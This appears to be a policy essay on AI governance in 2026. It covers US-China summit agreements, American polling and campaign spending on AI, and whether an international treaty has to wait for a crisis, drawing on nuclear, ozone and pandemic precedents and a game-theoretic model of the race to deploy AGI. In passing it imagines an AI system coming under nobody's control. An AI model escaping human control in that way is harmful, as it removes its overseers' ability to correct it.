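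In Shenzhen in November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work. Such a rule is very hard to check, because an officer who approves an AI's plan in two seconds counts as involved, and someone would still have to decide which operations are "major".

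This is progress compared with May, when the leaders could only say that they had talked, but it has little in common with a joint AI project. The agreements let each country keep racing while reducing the chance that an accident starts a war, and Bessent said the military promise had nothing to do with competition. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

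### Build at home first, or negotiate now?

Ball argued in April 2025 that there was no path to global governance of AI at the time, though he didn't rule it out forever. He said the United States should put its effort into rules at home. Under his plan, the government would license several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to meet a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. The government could remove bad certifiers.

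He prefers private bodies partly because he thinks governments adopt new technology slowly and underfund difficult work. The American office that enforces chip controls, for example, has had too little money and outdated computers despite support from both parties. Private bodies also operate across borders more easily than governments do. If a brief opportunity for international cooperation came, a country with a tested system could offer it to others instead of having to start from nothing.

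This is a good argument about preparation. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A government needs good practices of its own before it can share them. Ball doesn't oppose diplomacy, so the United States could follow his plan and keep the new dialogue going.

This argument is less convincing as a reason to put off anything more ambitious. A certifier in California can't make a Chinese laboratory more careful, and an AI disaster in either country could harm both. Domestic rules would reduce that danger only if China adopted similar ones.

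Waiting may also make a later agreement harder, because other governments are already choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO the next month. According to Sytnik, Washington has since drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American group. Singapore, a Pax Silica member, is still considering its invitation to WAICO. Once countries have trained their engineers with one side and bought its equipment, they will find it expensive to adopt the other's rules.

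China is already influencing those rules without a treaty. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's work on testing AI models, while a Western security expert complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. Standards are voluntary, but companies that meet them can sell abroad more easily. Many countries may already be using another system by the time the United States finishes building its own.

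Ball also provides one of the best arguments against delay. He thinks China will inevitably develop its own supply of advanced chips, and that American chip controls will then stop working as a tool of foreign policy. If he is right, the United States has more to offer China in a negotiation now than it will later.

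## Voters, companies and legislators

President Trump calls AI "almost completely good", but most American voters are more worried. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In the midterm elections a month later, candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children rather than an agreement to slow AI down.

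### What people agree to

Support for limits on AI depends heavily on the alternative pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. One statement was that governments should prohibit work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build and control it safely, and until the public strongly supports it. Of the respondents, 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat, 9% disagreed, and 24% were unsure.

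The institute campaigns for such a ban. The statement comes from its own Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the survey gave respondents no argument against it. Even so, they were less sure of it than of other principles it covered. For example, 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and only 14% were unsure.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) is more informative because respondents had to choose. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It described a ban as making it illegal, "for the time being", to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe, and guardrails as compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models.

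| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A ban easily beats doing nothing but loses by three to one to guardrails, and guardrails are what most legislators propose.

Pollsters with no position on AI get similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 30% said American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop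 AI completely. The difference probably comes from the wording, since Quinnipiac asked about a temporary stop.

Most people in the CBS survey also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. So at least half must hold both views. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that made people weigh safety against competition with China. Although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind.

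### Sharing with whom?

The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, as it does on nuclear technology and aviation. Overall, 55% were in favour, 26% were against and 19% were unsure. Support was lower among Republicans, with 49% in favour and 33% against. The question included the case for coordinating with allies and the objection that China would continue without restrictions. The result therefore measures support for common rules among allies more than for a treaty with China, and such rules don't require anyone to share models, chips or money. A formal domestic review of advanced models had more support in the same survey, with 65% in favour and 19% against.

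Sharing the benefits of AI is also popular, but the survey questions don't specify who would receive them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% agreed that AI's benefits and prosperity should be "shared broadly across society". A respondent could easily take this to mean American society, and could want higher taxes on AI companies without wanting the government to own a model. The 67% therefore can't be counted as support for either a joint AI project or public AI.

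Poll questions that mention foreign countries are less encouraging. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose a priority, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and 17% chose letting developers innovate freely. Limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries had 64% support. These people might still share AI with Canada or Kenya, but they would be hard to win over to a project that China could join later. An augmentation alliance would start with even less goodwill because of Americans' negative views of brain chips.

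### From agreeing to voting

A voter can agree with a pollster's statement without giving anything up, but has only one vote in each race and must use it on a candidate's whole programme. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

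If 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, half a percent is 1,500 voters. They wouldn't all want the same thing, as one may fear extinction and another may object to a nearby data centre. But a small number of voters can decide a close race if they care enough. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet both have swung elections.

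### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a few people with a lot at stake can defeat a majority. A political victory benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to free-ride. In a small group, one member may gain enough from winning to justify paying for the whole campaign.

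Suppose a safety law would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Suppose also that every $20 million of campaigning shifts the law's chances by two percentage points. A company that spends $20 million against the law saves $40 million on average, so it will spend the money even if the other four do nothing. A member of the public who gives $50 to support the law gains, on average, a tiny fraction of a cent. So the companies campaign while most of the public doesn't, and the law may fail even though it would leave the country $10 billion better off.

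The AI industry fits this description. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in one quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Any treaty that capped computing power would reduce a chip maker's sales, so Nvidia would have more reason to oppose the MIRI team's agreement than most domestic safety rules.

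Investors and executives have also funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, and Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. Most of that $166 million was for Republicans.

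Where companies build data centres, they and the people living nearby are both small groups with a lot at stake, and the residents can easily meet in person. Leading the Future concentrated its spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, where much of the building is happening. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November and reports that voters chose restrictions in all but one. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were zoning rules or approval requirements rather than bans.

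Public First, the main super PAC network in favour of stricter rules, raised $80 million, even though the benefits of the safety campaign would be spread across everyone. This seems to contradict Olson's argument, but half the money came from Anthropic, so the backers were another small group of rich donors rather than a mass movement. The Trump adviser David Sacks suspects regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

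Olson also thought large groups could organise through bodies that people had joined for other reasons, such as trade unions. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian organisations among its endorsers. These groups already have members and money, but few of their members joined to share AI with other countries. The people who would gain most from sharing live abroad and can't vote in American elections or legally donate to campaigns, and many of those who would gain from an augmentation alliance haven't been born yet.

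### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), they won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to a count that Merchant quotes, Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centres before ordering a pause.

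A few candidates did talk about catastrophe. An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia gave the same warning in his victory speech and accused technology leaders of digging bunkers for themselves, according to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*.

The industry's advertisements sometimes didn't mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first ads, which supported a Texas candidate, was instead about technology investment and beating China.

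| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which counted the results before two of Leading the Future's races had been called. Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its clearest success was in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. In November Leading the Future's side spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in heavily Republican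 South Carolina. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado.

Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The November results are therefore a poor measure of voters' support for either side's policy. A Republican consultant told McHugh and colleagues that the war with Iran and its effects at home were top factors for voters.

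### What the new Congress may do

Analysts expect the new Congress to begin with investigations. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Other Democrats want to make developers liable for harm or to tax data centres more heavily.

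How much of this will become law is uncertain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. According to National Law Review, many proposals may stall until after the 2028 election. Hashim (2026) is more hopeful in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. He expects a tough law on testing and approving the most powerful models within months, and thinks the defeat may lead Trump to replace his advisers and sign something he would once have rejected. That could happen, but Trump was still attacking "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit two weeks after the election.

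Very little of this agenda involves sharing AI. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) sort the investigations that lawmakers have promised under ten headings, including chips, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies, but none covers international cooperation. When other countries come up, Congress mostly wants to keep technology from them. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question chip sales to China and to look harder at companies that host Chinese open-weight models. National Law Review ranks chip export controls and children's online safety among the measures most likely to pass.

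A treaty would also be harder to pass than a domestic law. It needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so if everyone voted, 55 Democrats would need twelve Republicans to join them. A president can make other kinds of international agreement with less support, but Trump would still have to want one.

Domestic rules could nevertheless make a slowdown agreement easier later, because companies that already submit to audits would have less to fear from a treaty's inspectors. Restrictions on data centres would help less, because companies can build elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

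### Why electricity bills beat treaties

Voters don't dismiss the larger dangers. In the Associated Press survey, they rated human control of AI about as highly as protecting workers. But a threat to jobs is much easier to picture than a loss of control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, can imagine self-driving trucks going up and down the I-35 motorway around the clock. When he turned to losing control of AI, he talked about the film *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where it would end. Many people share his fear about jobs. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would probably reduce job opportunities.

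Voters get electricity bills every month, so a governor who makes data centres pay more for their power can point to the result before the next election. A slowdown agreement that worked would prevent a disaster, but nobody could show voters that it had done so. A joint AI project would cost money immediately, and many of its benefits would go to people in other countries. Children born in 2028 under an augmentation programme would be unlikely to start useful research before 2050, and there will be six more presidential elections by then.

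Candidates also know how to campaign on familiar subjects. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) observes that Democrats could fit data centres into their existing message on the cost of living and attack chatbot companies much as an earlier generation attacked tobacco companies. No recent American campaign offers a similar model for campaigning to share a powerful technology with the world.

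### Is concern rising fast enough?

Public opinion has moved less than supporters of international limits might suggest when they argue that AI politics is changing quickly. In September 2023, 63% of voters in a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute already wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The 69% in the Future of Life Institute's survey is only slightly higher, and the wording was different. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% wanted safety and data security rules even if development slowed, compared with 86% for a similar Quinnipiac question a year later. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed.

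AI has become much more important to voters. Hashim and colleagues say it affected almost nobody's vote at the previous election. By October 2026 it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and technology and AI were the sixth-largest topic of Democratic advertising. In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. If these trends continue, candidates in 2028 will need a position on AI that goes beyond opposing data centres.

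Growing attention could also divide the parties. In November 2025 the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In the Associated Press survey eleven months later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differed, so opinion may not really have changed. A split would matter because a treaty needs the votes of Republican senators, and Trump's voters are especially keen to stay ahead of China.

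A slowdown agreement could appeal to some of those voters in a way that a joint project could not. Many people who hesitate to slow down fear that China will pull ahead, but a verified agreement would slow China too. A candidate could offer them more safety without asking them to give up or share the American lead, but would have to convince them that inspectors could catch China cheating.

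## Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Even a candidate who won that argument would need a treaty to offer, and the United States and China aren't negotiating one. Many people who want a treaty expect one only after AI has done serious damage. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, gives the fullest version of this view. It argues that binding global rules on AI may become feasible only when inaction is worse for governments and companies than cooperation.

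### Preparing for a disaster nobody wants

Wilkinson and colleagues don't expect better summits or clearer principles to help much, because the main players want different things. The United States can regulate its companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one. China won't accept inspections that let outsiders see its models' weights and training methods. Middle powers worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Regulators are also outmatched. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

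A crisis could weaken these obstacles, because leaders would have to make decisions quickly and the people who normally block them would find it harder to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues imagine AI failures freezing financial markets, autonomous weapons provoking a deadly response, or a system that turns out to be under nobody's control. They don't want any of this to happen, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". But governments usually make rules after a disaster, and those rules are likely to be bad if nobody has prepared.

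Much of the paper is therefore about preparation. Governments would draft treaties in separate parts, so they could adopt the ones that suited the crisis, and would agree in advance which risks were unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would get a formal role in emergencies. Laws would define what triggers emergency powers and how courts could check them. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down and would share more information with governments. Officials would set up hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow. The paper's model is a 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty that phases down a family of refrigerants. American officials had led the drafting years before other governments were ready to agree.

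For the plan to work, states have to settle a draft treaty's main obligations before a crisis, but the paper itself argues that they can't agree on such things now. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that officials can write a text without committing their governments to it, and can leave enforcement and cost-sharing until later. That would save some time, but enforcement and cost-sharing are among the hardest things to negotiate during a crisis. Private researchers have already gone further than governments. Scher and colleagues and Forethought have written draft treaties, but no government has adopted them.

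### How a shock turns into a policy

The theory behind this comes mostly from two American political scientists. One of them, John Kingdon, described three streams that usually flow separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The political stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and somebody then has to persuade officials that a particular solution fits the problem they are now worried about.

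Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, and they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so officials can't quietly decide how serious an event is before everyone else has heard about it. *Preparing for a warning shot* explains that such an event helps campaigners because they can ask governments to respond to a failure that everyone has seen, rather than to act on a forecast.

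A shock mainly affects the problem stream, though. It doesn't produce a treaty, and it may or may not change what powerful people want. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows what a shock can achieve without the other two streams. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months and made politicians pay attention to AI. Several countries set up safety institutes, and governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain the following year, but they agreed only to a non-binding declaration.

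### Three reactors

Accidents at nuclear power stations are a useful comparison because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed when they happened. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, some perhaps influenced by *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident released 12 days earlier. The research group AI Impacts describes the harm as too small to measure. The United States tightened its rules and the industry founded a body to inspect its own plants, although AI Impacts notes that regulation was already getting stricter and companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

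No treaty followed the accident. Other governments asked for the American reports and reviewed their own plants, but no dangerous fallout had reached them, and the accident hadn't exposed any gap in international law.

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, no treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and the other on helping countries that have one.

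They could move so fast because the Soviet Union and its rivals belonged to the IAEA and trusted its experts, who had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The conventions were also modest. They required a government to report an accident and set out how others could help, but they set no rules for building or running reactors. Governments didn't agree on a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. MAGIC or Forethought's joint project would require far more of the United States and China than either 1986 convention required of the Soviet Union.

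The size of an accident evidently doesn't determine whether a treaty follows. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 got the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, but governments settled for a declaration. Most of the damage was in Japan, and countries that disliked stricter rules could point to the treaties they already had.

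Three Mile Island did eventually contribute to an international arrangement. After the accident, the American nuclear industry set up a system for operators to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the world's operators formed an association that copied it. A shock that produces no treaty may still produce something that governments or companies can use after the next shock.

### The ozone hole and Covid-19

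The Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful environmental treaties, followed a scientific discovery rather than an accident. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry held off most regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers.

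By the time scientists found the ozone hole, the United Nations Environment Programme had already brought governments together to discuss ozone depletion. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, so it switched from opposing limits to supporting them. Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science and pressed for a strong treaty in an administration that generally disliked regulation. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding less attractive.

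DuPont's role would be the hardest to repeat with AI, because DuPont could sell a different refrigerant, while a frontier developer has no equally profitable substitute for a more capable model. Unlike a ban, which would offer the developer nothing, a joint project could offer it a contract, as Forethought suggests.

Covid-19 did far more harm than the ozone hole or any reactor accident. Official figures put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, according to Chatham House. Scientists in many countries shared data and developed vaccines quickly, but the governments of rich countries bought up the early supplies, and the United States and China quarrelled over where the virus had come from.

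The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted one in 2025. It is legally binding, but the WHO can't enforce it, the United States hasn't joined, and negotiators postponed the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as the main warning against relying on a crisis, because its scale and urgency should have produced cooperation but it produced very little that lasted.

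### Two shocks that fed a race

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, making the new weapon's effects clear to everyone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Some describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leading figures seriously discussed giving the weapon up. In 1946 an American committee proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June.

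BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* says that a proposal as extreme as the Baruch Plan became official American policy because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and there was already a sense of crisis in world affairs. But the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, since the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. It rejected the plan, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the weapon from anyone else.

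This is the closest precedent for a joint AI project, and it is discouraging. The shock created an opportunity for agreement, and the leading power itself proposed a detailed plan. The plan still failed because its terms looked unfair to the state that was behind. Forethought's design has the same weakness, since China would have very little say in it.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, harmed nobody, but Americans took it as proof that their rival was ahead and might soon be able to put nuclear warheads in space. Less than a year later Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The idea of spending far more on basic research was already familiar. Vannevar Bush, who ran American science during the war, had asked for $33.5 million a year for such a foundation, but it got $3.5 million in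 its first full year. His plan for a national programme was in effect the draft already available when Sputnik made more spending politically possible.

### Five conditions

Five conditions seem to separate the shocks that led to strong agreements from the rest: a trusted international body with the right expertise was already at work, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, the key states had compatible goals, and a workable solution was ready. The table applies these conditions to the seven cases, though several entries are debatable.

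| Shock | Trusted body in place? | Cause clear? | Harm crossed borders? | Interests aligned? | Solution ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Baruch Plan failed |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Yes | No | No | Only a national one | Faster race |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only national ones | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
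| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes, but weak | No | Yes | No | Partly | Weak agreement, 2025 |

Only the ozone hole and Chernobyl meet all five conditions. That fits the theory, but seven famous cases can't show which condition leads to agreement, because the conditions tend to appear together. Once a treaty exists, it is also easy to conclude in hindsight that interests were aligned.

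Chatham House's other cases help a little. The financial crisis of 2007–08 froze credit in every major economy at once, and central banks and finance ministries knew what was happening and had the authority to act. New international rules on bank capital followed, although poorer countries had little say in them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little new international regulation followed because no institution was responsible for producing it.

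An AI accident today would look more like WannaCry than like Chernobyl. No international body has both the technical expertise and the trust that the IAEA had in 1986. Investigators can trace radioactive fallout to one reactor, but they might have to decide whether an AI failure was caused by the model, the company that deployed it, the customer who gave it too much access or an attacker who tricked it. The harm could easily cross borders, but the interests of the United States and China would still conflict unless the accident frightened both governments.

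### Agreements without a disaster

States have signed some treaties without a disaster to prompt them. In 1959 twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets members inspect one another's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. A near miss can also be enough to bring about agreement. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests.

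The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 show that rivals could agree on inspections and limits during the Cold War. But neither superpower was making money in Antarctica in 1959, and the 1967 treaty let both continue racing to the Moon. Frontier AI is already profitable and militarily useful, so governments would have to give up something they already have rather than something they might want later.

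The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that people who wait for a disaster are comparing AI with the wrong risks. Politicians could safely wait for a reactor accident because it was unlikely to kill them. An AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, and might come without a smaller one first. Krueger thinks politicians who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. He also expects job losses to create political will, and says concern has grown steadily for 15 years and very fast since the start of 2026.

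The polls support this for attention to AI, but much less for views on regulating it. Krueger's best historical example also partly undercuts his argument. Governments understood the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building it. After the war, both superpowers said they wanted disarmament but couldn't agree on how to do it. A reader of the essay doubted that politicians would recognize the danger through reasoning, because most people's beliefs change when something affects them emotionally. The reader suggested vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real disaster.

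Others object to depending on disasters at all. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* calls it a fantasy that smaller accidents will bring the AI safety movement easy support. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wouldn't be surprised if people responded to a frightening and fairly clear warning with half-measures, or in a way that backfired. They still want governments to start organising now, partly to be ready to use a warning if one comes.

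### What the Washington Naval Treaty shows

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is even more doubtful about treaties made in advance. Leicht thinks supporters wrongly treat AI as a coordination problem that a clever enough design could solve to everyone's satisfaction. In Leicht's view, no design will attract the United States, because it wants very little from other countries on AI. Leicht cites the proposal for an AI organisation like Intelsat as an example of a design that won't attract the United States, which no longer makes even small concessions to allies for the sake of leading the free world.

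Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law about products and almost failed when AI became a major economic and political issue during the negotiations. Heads of government had little reason to trust compromises that junior officials had reached when the subject seemed less important. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could face several such changes.

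Leicht's main example of a window for agreement opening is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which didn't require a new disaster. Years after the First World War, the victors were still competing to build warships despite the obvious waste. But the race had become too expensive for the countries that were winning it. The British found that they couldn't afford to continue, and the Americans had little need for a larger navy. The treaty limited the battleships of five powers and held until Japan abandoned it in the 1930s.

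The expense of developing AI could also become hard to sustain, but companies pay most of it. If investors stopped funding them, the race might slow without any treaty. If governments took over the funding, each would have a reason to share the expense, so financial exhaustion favours a joint project more than fear does. It gives governments little reason to cooperate on intelligence augmentation, which is cheap by comparison.

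Leicht expects narrow agreements, reached one at a time in response to specific problems such as AI-assisted attacks or the spread of powerful models to terrorists. Leicht's example to follow is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, because it dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of the United States, Russia and China, though Leicht concedes that it didn't last. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what angry leaders may agree to when they sideline their experts. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, Leicht wants workable proposals "in the drawer", but only small ones that tired leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. A plan to found a joint laboratory or fund decades of biology would be too large.

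### Why a bigger disaster might not slow the race

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason to expect little from a shock. In Tan's model, two states are racing to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the second state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

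- **Deploying first:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Coming second:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of deploying first, (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. The disaster term cancels because both states suffer the disaster equally, whichever of them causes it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and goes entirely to the winner, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. The table shows what happens when an accident convinces both governments that a disaster would be twice as bad as they had thought.

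| | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −60 | −160 |
| Come second | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 40 | 40 |

Both governments deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to 220 when the damage from a disaster is 200, and from 20 to 420 when the damage is 400. A worse disaster increases the expected loss from deploying but doesn't make either state less willing to deploy.

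A shock can even speed up the race to AGI if each government thinks it is more careful than its rival, because greater fear of a disaster then gives it a stronger reason to deploy first. Suppose a government gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 40% chance. If the harm from a disaster rises from 200 to 400, the advantage of deploying first rises from 60 to 80.

The argument depends on the assumption that a state that waits faces the same disaster with the same probability, because somebody else will deploy. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reluctant the state is to start one.

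If a government thinks its own restraint might lead the rival to hold back, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose each state gets 0 when neither deploys. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, waiting is better than deploying first when there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will wait too. If the loss would be 400, a 20% chance is enough. Similarly, in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to join a shared project, fear also meant they needed less trust. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that has a similar result. In that model, states choose before the race starts, and restraint becomes stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

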